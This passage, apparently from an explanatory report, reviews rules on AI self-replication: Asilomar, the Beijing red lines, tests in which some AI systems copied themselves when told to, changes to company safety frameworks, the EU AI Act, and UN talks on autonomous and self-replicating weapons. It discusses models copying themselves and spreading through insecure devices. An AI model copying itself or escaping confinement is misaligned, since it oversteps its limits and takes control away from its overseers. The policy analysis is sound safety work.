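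For AI, the first well-known statement was the Asilomar AI Principles, from a January 2017 conference in California. Pan and colleagues list Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis among those who endorsed them, and describe them as a warning that self-replication and self-improvement would be enough for AI to outsmart humanity. The relevant principle only calls for strict safety and control measures for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could quickly raise their quality or number. On a literal reading, it would not apply to a general-purpose model that turned out to be able to copy itself without being designed to.

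In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on a stricter rule, though they had no power to enforce it. One of their "red lines" was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covers what a system can do, whatever its purpose. In the Fudan tests, 11 of the 32 systems copied themselves without assistance, although they had been told to do so. On a literal reading, they had crossed the line within about a year of the meeting.

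AI companies did have such power over their own models, but they loosened their rules on replication. Air and colleagues trace the changes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally made autonomous replication a trigger for ASL-3, a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft of a model. In October 2024, version 2.0 made it a "checkpoint" that did not require ASL-3, and in 2026, version 3.0 left it out of the ASL-3 thresholds. In 2025, OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework, moving replication from the "tracked" abilities, which can hold up a release, to a list of research subjects. When Air and colleagues published their paper in May 2026, replication alone did not trigger these safeguards at either company.

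Anthropic's reason in 2024 was that this level of autonomy was a step toward more dangerous abilities, such as greatly speeding up AI research. If a model reached the checkpoint, the company would test it further and prepare stronger safeguards sooner. OpenAI reserved its tracked list for abilities with a plausible, measurable route to severe harm that would be new and either sudden or irreversible. It judged that replication could contribute to severe harm but did not yet meet all these conditions.

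This has some merit, because copying a file hurts nobody and OpenAI still tracks hacking, which is what lets a copy get onto someone else's computer. But a model could spread through badly protected devices with ordinary hacking skill, well below the level that would trigger a cybersecurity safeguard. Replication also makes harm harder to undo, because defenders have to find every copy. And no company's framework applies to an open-weight model that another company has released.

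A single trigger for "replication" in a company's safety rules would cover both worms that people release on purpose and models that copy themselves unprompted, but the two need different safeguards. For worms, the company should limit who can use the model and which tasks it will perform. For a model that might copy itself, the company should protect the weights from the model and confine it during training and tests, before any customer has access.

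The preamble of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a binding law, lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks of general-purpose AI. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such systemic risks. The Act does not ban self-copying, and it exempts systems built only for military use.

### Where the talks on autonomous weapons stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports.

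A group of government experts finished three years of work in September 2026 by agreeing on "elements" for a possible instrument. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, 70 of them members of the treaty. Those 70 were about 55 percent of the membership, enough to win a vote but not for consensus. At a preparatory meeting that month, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said his government saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to keep control of its weapons. Austria's delegate warned that another round of discussion would not settle the questions the experts had left open.

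The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

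The conference agreed to spend two more years working to "develop" an instrument. The experts can recommend making it a binding protocol, so the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called that possibility "still open", as quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, was less pleased, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee only a month earlier. Because consensus gives the states most interested in these weapons a veto, a weak or voluntary text looks more likely than a ban, unless the majority takes the matter to a forum that votes.

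The UN General Assembly might be such a forum. In resolution 80/57, it named the spread of these weapons to non-state actors as a concern, which is close to the fear that small groups will get the means of mass killing. But a treaty would bind Russia and the United States only if they joined it.

### Whether any rule covers weapons that copy themselves

The Biological Weapons Convention already covers living weapons. It bans developing, making and keeping germs for hostile purposes, "whatever their origin or method of production", so it should also cover engineered bacteria and mirror bacteria. Its weakness is that it has no system of inspections.

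No treaty mentions self-replicating machines. The laws of war already forbid weapons whose effects an army can't limit, and using a machine that multiplied in the open would break that rule. A 1977 convention against hostile changes to the environment might also apply, because its definition includes manipulating the Earth's living things on a large scale. But that convention bans only the use of such methods, so it wouldn't stop research on a weapon that might escape from the laboratory.

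The December 2025 *Rolling text*, a draft on autonomous weapons from the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), does not mention replication, but an uncontrolled replicator would break several of its provisions. Under the draft, states should limit how long a weapon operates, where it operates, and how many attacks it can make by itself. They should also keep it inside a defined perimeter, make sure it cannot significantly change its own mission, and be able to switch it off in time or have it destroy itself.

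The draft might not apply to a replicator at all. It describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target". A swarm of drones fits that description. Grey goo would consume whatever it touched, so its makers could argue that it selected nothing. If a factory built both drones and more factories, only the drones would count as weapons.

The final text of September 2026 is weaker on design and development, the stages that matter most for self-replicating weapons. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and others had references to these stages removed. Rules on use can still prevent most of the harm from an ordinary weapon, because each attack needs another decision or another missile, but the last reliable chance to prevent harm from a self-replicating weapon is before anyone builds it.

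The December draft also contains an exception to its rule against making or stockpiling autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. States may keep some for training and for developing countermeasures, "only in the minimum quantity necessary". This exception would be harmless for drones, but for a weapon that copies itself, even the minimum quantity of one is enough to start an outbreak.
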